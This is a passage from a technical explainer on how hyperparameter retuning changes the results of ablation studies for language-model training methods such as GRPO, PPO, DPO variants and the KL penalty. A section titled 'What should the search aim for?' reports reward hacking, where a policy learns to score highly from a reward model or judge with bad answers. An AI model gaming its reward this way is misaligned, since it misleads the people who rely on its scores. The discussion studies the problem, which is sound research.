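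This compares whole recipes, so it can't show what any single part of ProRL-V2 contributes, but it does show that a recipe without most of those parts can reach about the same score. Extra tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because He and colleagues didn't tune the settings for either model, although they did benefit from other people's tuning by taking the settings from common practice. They report no repeat runs, and leads of 1.8 and 0.5 points could easily be chance. The conclusion that the simple recipe roughly matches the complex ones doesn't depend on those leads.

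He and colleagues also tried adding parts to their recipe. When they penalised answers that ran into the last 4,000 tokens of the limit, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. When they kept the penalty and also switched to a more lenient checker, which accepts some correct answers that the strict one marks wrong, accuracy levelled off at 45%. In both cases the model's choice of tokens became much less varied. They suggest that the penalty pushed the model towards short answers before it had explored enough.

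Both additions ran at settings that had worked without them, so the comparison may be biased against them, like any test that adds a component to a tuned baseline. The penalty's strength, the length at which it starts and the clipping limit could all need different values. As with weight decay, a well-tuned penalty can't do worse than none, and He and colleagues note that the same penalty works in DAPO. Their result shows that the penalty did harm at these settings. They tested the lenient checker only together with the penalty, so we don't know what it would have done alone.

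The drops are also small relative to other variation in the score. Five points on AIME 2024 is one and a half problems. The basic recipe scores 52.6% on this benchmark in the paper's main results and 58% at the end of its training curve, so the choice of checkpoint or scoring method probably matters about as much as the penalty did.

All these results concern mathematical reasoning. None of the benchmarks measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or tells the truth, so the results can't show which parts of alignment training are needed for safe behaviour.

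### Techniques that help one model and hurt another

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested several of these techniques separately, also on mathematics. They used models with 4 and 8 billion weights, each in a base version, which had only learned to predict text, and an aligned version, which had already had further training. The effect of a technique often depended on the model or the data:

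| Technique | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models, with little effect or some harm |
| Giving every token equal weight in the loss, instead of every answer | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did better with equal weight per answer |
| Removing the division by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, with little difference |
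| Ignoring answers that exceed the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens, with much less benefit |

Dividing by the standard deviation destabilises training when a model answers nearly every problem correctly, because the few wrong answers cause very large updates. If the model answers 99% of the problems in a batch correctly, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Subtracting the average gives a wrong answer an adjusted reward of −0.99, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this into about −10. On hard problems the rewards vary more, so the division changes little.

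Liu and colleagues then combined just two techniques, a modified normalisation step and equal weight for every token, in a method called Lite PPO. It outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. On the smaller base model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed.

The published configuration lists one learning rate, 0.000001, and one seed. A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse, as with the networks that lacked batch normalisation. But Liu and colleagues varied the upper clipping limit, from 0.2 to 0.32 above a ratio of one. The best value was 0.32 for the aligned model with 4 billion weights and 0.28 for the one with 8 billion. Researchers usually copy 0.28 from DAPO, so an ablation on the smaller model would probably understate the benefit of clip-higher.

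### Direct alignment methods after a shared search

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful tuning in this area. It compares eight methods that, like DPO, learn directly from pairs of answers. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no separate fine-tuning stage, and their loss combined a term for imitating good answers with a term for preferring them to bad ones.

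Gorbatovski and colleagues tested what happens when the imitation moves into a stage of its own. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version of an 8-billion-weight model. The scores are the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to a fixed competitor's, adjusted for length:

| Version | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, both loss terms | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuning stage, then both loss terms | 13.4 | 11.4 |
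| Fine-tuning stage, then the preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

After retuning, a separate fine-tuning stage improves ORPO by 9.3 points, but only if the imitation term is removed from the later loss. In an ablation that kept this term, the stage would have appeared slightly harmful.

The best learning rate also differed by a factor of 20, from 0.00001 for one-stage ORPO to 0.0000005 for the best version. The researchers chose a separate search range for each, and both rates lie at the edge of their ranges, so a wider search might change the gap.

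They also added a strength setting, β, to ORPO and ASFT, which had effectively fixed it at 1. Tuning β on a Reddit summarisation task raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points to 90.2% and ASFT's by 43.4 points to 87.2%. The gap between the two methods must therefore have been roughly 39 points with β at 1, and tuning reduced it to 3.

All eight methods then had a similar search, in most cases over at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. They finished between 87.2% and 92.6% on the summaries. On ArenaHard, a harder test of following instructions, a clearer difference remained for the 8-billion-weight model. The four methods that train on the difference between the two answers' scores reached 19.0% to 21.5%, while the four that push each answer's score up or down separately reached 13.5% to 17.3%. Results were mixed for a 3-billion-weight model.

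In one experiment, they cut the fine-tuning data but froze the hyperparameters at the values they had selected with all of it. With 10% of the data, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full set. Retuning could only have improved the scores with less data, so this is good evidence that most of the data wasn't needed to score nearly as well. They also skipped the fine-tuning stage at the same settings, and the models did much worse. That drop is harder to interpret, because the best learning rate may be very different for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

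These experiments compare direct methods only with one another, not with RLHF, so they don't show whether removing the reward model hurts performance after retuning.

### Removing the critic

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested the critic more thoroughly in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, comparing PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size (here, the number of answers or episodes used for each update) and how heavily PPO relied on its critic.

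The critic makes the gradient less noisy, but its errors can also point the gradient in a slightly wrong direction. A larger batch averages out noise and does nothing about a consistent error. Wei and colleagues measure the accuracy of an update by the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. They approximate its expected value as:

c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the accuracy that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 16 answers per batch, PPO's accuracy is about 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.13. With 4,096, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.90. The two are equal at a batch size of 1,500, so an ablation would show that removing the critic lowers accuracy below that size and raises it above.

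The experiments largely followed this pattern. In mathematics, PPO led with small batches. At 256 answers per batch, GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied least on its critic, and at about 1,000 it overtook the version that relied heavily on its critic. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO caught up only at about 2,000, the largest batch tested. On the longest HalfCheetah task, two of the three versions of PPO were still ahead at a batch size of 65,536. Once GRPO had caught up, it needed less compute than PPO because it has no critic to train.

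The critics in these experiments could also see information hidden from the policy, including the correct answers to mathematics problems, which probably helped PPO. The learning rate was the same at every batch size. Larger batches usually work better with higher learning rates, so tuning the rate for each batch size could change the points at which GRPO catches up.

A critic can also be bad enough to make training worse. *EVPO* (2026) found that a measure called explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps. If it is negative, the critic's predictions are worse than predicting the average reward every time. The result of ablating a critic therefore also depends on how well the researcher trained it.

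### Weakening the KL penalty

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning still needs the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large-scale recipes that train successfully without the penalty, and describes it as a hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) calls removing the penalty "often unwise" because it helps prevent incoherent outputs, but accepts that it limits how much the policy can improve.

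Some of the disagreement may come from how the penalty is implemented. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that some implementations give biased gradients, which can make training unstable or even collapse. The penalty could also stabilise training on answers from an older version of the policy. Removing a badly implemented penalty may therefore improve the score even if a correct one would have helped.

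A small experiment by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, suggests that the learning rate matters too. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles that use symbols in place of numbers. Before the reinforcement learning, they had taught it to solve the puzzles by working forwards, backwards or either way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers near the end of training, with eight answers per problem:

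| Strategies taught | Learning rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 0.00001 | 53% | 53% |
| Backwards | 0.00005 | 55% | 14% |
| Forwards | 0.00001 | 58% | 60% |
| Forwards | 0.00005 | 56% | 54% |
| Both | 0.00001 | 96% | 97% |
| Both | 0.00005 | 96% | 54% |

For the model that worked backwards, the stronger penalty did best at the higher learning rate, scoring 55%. Halving the penalty at that rate lowered the score by 41 points. At the lower rate, the weaker penalty reached 53%, so retuning the learning rate reduced the gap from 41 points to two. This may be because smaller steps already keep the policy from moving too far, so it needs less of a penalty.

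Krishnamurthy and colleagues weakened the penalty rather than removing it, and tried only two learning rates. The pattern didn't recur with 16 answers per problem. The model that knew both strategies got about half the puzzles right at the higher learning rate with either penalty. The task is also artificial, and a program can check every answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the penalty protects against a faulty reward, its original purpose.

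### What should the search aim for?

Retuning requires a score to optimize. In the arithmetic puzzles, the score measures correct answers, which are exactly what the researchers want. In RLHF, the reward model only estimates what people want, and a policy can learn to get high scores from it with bad answers, a problem called reward hacking.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using a larger language model to judge its answers. The judge could see the correct answers, but the smaller model still learned to exploit it, and the true reward collapsed.

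If researchers tune a reduced method on a reward like this, the search may select the configuration that exploits it best. Suppose a method without the KL penalty gives these results:

| Learning rate | Reward model's score | Quality as rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 6 | 70 |
| 0.000001 | 8 | 72 |
| 0.000002 | 10 | 55 |

The full method has a quality of 74 at its best rate, 0.000001. Removing the penalty without retuning lowers quality by two points. When a search guided by the reward model retunes the rate, it selects 0.000002, and the drop grows to 19 points. Retuning can only shrink a gap measured at the full method's best settings if the search improves the same score that the researcher reports, which this search does not.

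Reporting the reward model's score as well would create the opposite error. The penalty keeps the policy from reaching the highest reward it otherwise could. With perfect optimisation, removing the penalty therefore cannot lower that score, so the ablation would make the penalty look useless or harmful regardless of its effect on the quality of the answers.

Rules that check only the final answer can also reward wrong reasoning. Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false problems because models got them right with wrong reasoning. The hyperparameter search should therefore use a score that the policy did not train on, such as human ratings or a separate judge, on new prompts. People can't rate every trial, but they can rate a few answers from each of the leading configurations. Gorbatovski and colleagues used judge models to compare methods on instruction following, then repeated the comparison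 on math problems with checkable answers.

### When another setting does the same job

A hyperparameter search may also find another way to do what the removed part did. The policy starts identical to the reference model and drifts away during training, so stopping early limits the drift much as a KL penalty does, a comparison Gao and colleagues drew in 2022. If the search can vary the number of training steps, removing the penalty may do little harm. If the number stays fixed at a value that suited training with the penalty, the policy may go on to exploit the reward model, which would make the penalty look essential.

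The reward model's score may keep rising while the answers get worse, so a researcher who uses early stopping needs another measure of answer quality to decide when to stop.

A new component can also do the job of one that was removed. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which steers training away from solutions where a small change in the policy would change the reward sharply. They argue that such solutions often exploit errors. The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in their tests with reward models, rule-based rewards and judges. Because they swapped one penalty for the other, their results don't show that training is safe with neither. Like cropping and weight decay in the photograph classifier, each penalty may be dispensable only while the other is present.

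### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Comparing one score per method hides these substitutions. Plotting answer quality against distance from the reference model gives a better comparison. The researcher varies β and the learning rate for the full method, and for the method without the penalty, varies the learning rate and saves the model at several points during training. Each method then has a curve showing the best quality it reached at each distance.

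If the two curves coincide, the penalty only selects a point that early stopping could also have reached. If the full method's curve is higher, the penalty improves the answers in a way early stopping doesn't. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted similar curves for their eight methods, using the best learning rate at each β. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the methods that train on score differences reached higher quality, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

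A model may have to move far from the reference model to learn better reasoning, so distance is not harmful in itself. The researcher should also measure safety directly, for example by how often the model helps with dangerous requests, states falsehoods or agrees with a user's mistakes. The researcher should choose the settings without using some of these measures, so that luck in the test prompts can't inflate their results.

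Each safety measure also needs its own tolerance, because a component that adds nothing to average quality may still prevent rare failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and removing a component doubles that rate. Average quality would hardly change, since only one more answer in 1,000 would be harmful. An 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 24,000 prompts for each model, using the earlier formula for the number of runs with prompts in place of runs.

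## Can an ablation table count the necessary components?

The number of components that count as necessary in an ablation table depends on the tolerance, the tuning budget, the measure of performance, and whether the researcher removes components one at a time or together. Three rows with a loss above the tolerance therefore don't establish that the method has three necessary components. Two careful researchers can get different counts for the same method, even if their scores contain no noise.

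### Two stabilising components and a learning rate

In this invented example, a training method includes a normalisation step and a cap on the size of the gradient, both of which help to keep training stable. The researcher tunes the learning rate for the full method, tests every combination at that rate, and then retunes the rate for each combination:

| Components present | Score at the frozen rate | Score after retuning |
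|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 80 |
| Normalisation only | 79 | 79 |
| Cap only | 79 | 79 |
| Neither | 20 | 78.5 |

Suppose a drop of up to two points is tolerable. Removing either component alone lowers the score by one point, so an ordinary ablation table shows no necessary component. Removing both at the frozen rate lowers it by 60 points, so the method needs at least one of them at that rate. Removing both and retuning lowers it by only 1.5 points, so the method then needs neither.

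At the frozen learning rate, either component can stop the steps from overshooting, so removing just one does little harm, but removing both makes training diverge. Retuning without them finds a lower rate at which the steps are too small to overshoot. A single count of necessary components can't show that the normalisation step, the cap or a lower learning rate can each keep training stable, and that the method needs at least one of them.

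A component's value therefore depends on what else is present. At the frozen rate, normalisation adds one point when the cap is present and 59 when it isn't. *DAGLoop* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, defines a component's marginal effect relative to a particular set of other components. It also proves that the scores of the baseline and the complete method can't show whether a later addition helped. In the example, the method could score 20 with neither component and 80 with both whether normalisation alone scored 79, in which case adding the cap gained a point, or 85, in which case adding it lost five.

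### How the other choices change the count

The tolerance changes the count even when the scores stay the same. At a tolerance of 0.5 points, each component is necessary, because removing either one lowers the score by a full point. At 1.2 points, the researcher can remove either component but not both, because removing both lowers the score by 1.5 points after retuning. At two points, the researcher can remove both. Krishnamachari advises researchers to set such a margin before they see the data and to base it on something substantive, such as a known noise floor, instead of a round number.

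The tuning budget matters because the search has to reach the substitute. Suppose training without either component is stable only below a quarter of the frozen rate. If the search stops at half the frozen rate, the best score is near 20, and the researcher concludes that the method needs one of the components. If the search continues to an eighth, it could find the score of 78.5. The choice of search space has the same effect, as with early stopping and the KL penalty.

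Whether a component counts as necessary can also depend on how performance is measured. Training at a lower learning rate may take much longer, as it did for Bjorck and colleagues' network without batch normalisation. If the researcher measures the compute needed to reach a score of 75, the method may still need one of the stabilising components.

*An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) reports that, for an algorithm that finds topics in documents, the most important hyperparameter differed between prediction quality and running time. Across 288 configurations, batch size alone accounted for 65% of the variation in how well the algorithm predicted text, but only 21% of the variation in running time. A setting that controls how quickly the algorithm forgets old information accounted for 54% of the variation in running time.

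### Testing combinations

The check that takes the least compute is to remove all the seemingly dispensable components at once. In the earlier example, five of eight components seemed dispensable when each was removed alone with hyperparameters frozen. One more hyperparameter search, with all five missing, would show whether they can go together. If performance drops by more than the tolerance, the researcher can restore components until it no longer does, although this may not find the smallest set that works.

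Testing every combination is the most thorough design. It lets the researcher calculate how much two components interact, using a formula that *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, applies to its own ablation:

interaction = M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀

M₁₁ is the score with both components, M₁₀ and M₀₁ are the scores with one, and M₀₀ is the score with neither. In the invented example, the interaction at the frozen learning rate is 80 − 79 − 79 + 20 = −58. A negative interaction means the components partly provide the same benefit. After retuning, the interaction is only 0.5, because the new learning rate provides that benefit instead.

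Testing every combination of eight components requires 256 versions of the method, while an ordinary ablation table requires nine, including the full method. If each version gets a 50-trial hyperparameter search, that makes 12,800 training runs. Even a few components can be too many if each run is expensive. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that one full run of its system for solving reasoning puzzles costs about $2,400. Running all 16 combinations of four components would cost about $38,000, without repeats. The paper instead relied mainly on analysing a single existing run, and it acknowledges that this can't reveal interactions.

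Researchers can also test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent using eight of the 16 possible combinations, those with none, two or all four of the components. In this design, an interaction between two components can't distort the estimated average effect of any single component.

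The design can't separate the interaction between one pair of components from the interaction between the other two, because both calculations use the same eight scores in the same way. It also leaves out every version with exactly one component missing, so the researcher has to estimate their scores or run them separately. *CONCORD-Rec* saves runs differently. It trains all eight combinations of three components, then adds a fourth component only to the best combination and the most informative controls. This would miss an interaction that appears only in combinations where the fourth component wasn't tested.

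The scores from all combinations can be hard to summarise. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to hyperparameters. The method averages what each part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. In the invented example, normalisation adds 59 points if it comes first and one if it comes second, so its Shapley value at the frozen rate is 30 points. After retuning, it is 0.75 points. Sharing the credit equally is reasonable, but a Shapley value of 30 doesn't make a component necessary, since the other one could replace it.

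Across several tuning benchmarks, Wever and colleagues found interactions involving many hyperparameters at once, but effects involving only a few at a time explained most of the improvement. If components behave similarly, removing each pair in turn would catch most of the important substitutions, and eight components have only 28 pairs. This test would still miss three components that can each do the same job, because removing any two leaves the third.

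### Removing components step by step

Another design removes components one at a time and retunes after each removal. In each round, the researcher tries removing each remaining component, retunes each resulting version, and permanently drops the component whose removal lowers performance least. The process stops when removing any remaining component would lower performance by more than the tolerance.

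The researcher should measure each loss from the original full method's score. If the researcher measures from the previous step instead, eight removals that each lower the score by 1.5 points could lower it by 12 points in total without any step exceeding a two-point tolerance.

With eight components, this takes at most 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 searches, or 1,800 runs at 50 trials each. In the invented example, the researcher would lose one point by removing the first component and a total of 1.5 points after removing the second, and so would correctly find that both can be removed.

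Stepwise removal can miss components that can be removed together but not separately. Suppose each of two components corrects a problem that the other creates, so removing either one lowers the score by ten points, but removing both lowers it by only one. The process stops in the first round and counts both components as necessary.

The order of removal can also change the result. If the learning rate stayed frozen in the invented example, dropping either normalisation or the cap would make the other necessary. The count would be one in either order, but the necessary component would differ. If one component could replace two others, even the count could depend on the order.

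### Ablation paths between two configurations

*Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation* (Fawcett and Hoos, 2016) presents a method for explaining why one configuration beats another. The method starts from one configuration and changes its settings to those of the other, one per round. In each round, it tries every setting that still differs and keeps the change that gives the best score.

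An ablation of components can use the same approach. In the invented example, the path could start from the full method at the frozen rate and end with neither component at the lower rate. Suppose any version with at least one component scores 78.7 at the lower rate. The path then removes one component (score 79), lowers the rate (78.7), and removes the other component (78.5). It shows that the learning rate has to fall before the second component can be removed.

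If the configurations differ in p ways, a path takes up to p(p + 1)/2 runs per seed. Eight components and three changed hyperparameters would need up to 66. Fawcett and Hoos studied solvers for logic, optimisation and planning problems, and had to test each solver on many problems instead of a few seeds. With 25 differences and 1,000 problems, a path could take 325,000 runs. They dropped a candidate once it was clearly worse than the others, which cut one analysis from 32 days of processor time to 4.6.

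Their results show how strongly a count can depend on the tolerance. An automated search had changed 20 of the 76 settings of CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program. One of those changes accounted for 87.64% of the improvement, and three together accounted for 99.58%. Only one change is necessary if a user will give up 15% of the improvement, but three are necessary if the user will give up only 1%.

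The direction of the path can also change the list. For one planning task, Fawcett and Hoos ran the analysis from the default settings to the tuned ones and then in reverse. Two settings accounted for 85.99% of the improvement in one direction, and two other settings accounted for 88.09% in the other direction.

A path can also undervalue changes that work only together. On another planning task, one setting had no effect until a second setting took certain values, and changing the second setting alone gained almost nothing. The path changed these two settings only in its last two rounds out of 16, although together they cut the average running time, including a penalty for failures, from 1.01 to 0.66 seconds. Fawcett and Hoos suggest changing such linked settings at the same time. Paths are also limited for training methods because each hyperparameter can take only its starting or final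 value. If a version partway along the path would work best with a learning rate between those values, the path will underrate that version.

### Dividing up the variation in scores

The analysis by Hutter and colleagues uses runs from across the whole search space. They fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the score from the configuration. For each hyperparameter, they average the predictions over all values of the others and measure how much this average varies. They then do the same for pairs, after subtracting the effects of each member alone. The importance of a hyperparameter or a group U is:

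share of U = variance due to U / total variance

A component that can be switched on or off can be an input. The calculation needs no new training if an earlier search has already tried configurations with and without each component. In their experiments, computing the effects of single settings took seconds or minutes. Across their solver benchmarks, single settings explained 20% to 88% of the variation, and pairs explained up to 45%.

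The disadvantage is that the average includes many bad configurations. For CPLEX on one set of problems, single settings explained 55% of the variation overall but only 2% among the best quarter of configurations. Much of the overall variation came from settings that users should leave at their defaults. A component that prevents divergence at high learning rates could similarly account for a large share of the variation even if a well-tuned method doesn't need it.

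A share of variance also doesn't show how large an effect is. In the invented example, each component accounts for 34% of the variance at the frozen rate, and their interaction accounts for 32%. After retuning, each component's share rises to 47%, even though the four scores now differ by at most 1.5 points. A researcher can't compare a share of variance with a tolerance in points, so this design is better for finding interactions worth testing than for counting necessary components.

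For eight components, the main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 8 reduced methods | Components that replace each other |
| Test every combination | 256 versions | Substitution by any hyperparameter left frozen |
| Remove in steps, retuning each time | Up to 36 searches | Components that can go only together |
| Follow an ablation path, with three hyperparameters | Up to 66 runs per seed | Settings between the two configurations |
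| Divide up the variance | Existing runs, if they cover the components | Small effects among good configurations |

### Fewer parts or easier tuning?

Suppose the full method in the invented example trains well across 40% of the learning-rate range, and the method with neither component does so across only 10%. Whether the smaller method is simpler depends on how we measure simplicity.

Measured by the number of parts, a method with fewer components is simpler. It has less code to maintain, fewer places for mistakes and fewer interactions for a researcher to understand. Counting parts also discourages unnecessary additions. *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021) warns that automated search can produce overly complex algorithms, and that elements with little effect may be unnecessary.

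The smaller method may be more complicated if complexity is measured by the work needed to get good results. A researcher using random search needs five trials with the full method, but 22 with the smaller one, to have a 90% chance of finding a workable learning rate. The gap measured after retuning doesn't include this extra tuning, as with Crawshaw and colleagues' Momo component.

Averaging a method's scores over all hyperparameter settings partly accounts for its sensitivity to them. Hutter and colleagues compared types of model in a machine-learning toolkit this way, and noted that the average favours methods that are robust to their settings. But it can favour a robust method that never reaches the best score.

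The full method's components can add hyperparameters, which may cancel its tuning advantage. If normalisation and the cap each have a strength that works over only half its range, and these strengths don't interact, the share of workable configurations falls from 40% to 10%. The full method then needs 22 trials, the same as the smaller method, which has fewer parts and is no harder to tune. If default strengths work on every task, the full method still needs only five trials.

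A paper that proposes a simpler method can report how many components each version has and how many trials it needs to come within the tolerance of the full method's best score. If the search was random, the researcher can estimate the number of trials from Dodge and colleagues' curves.
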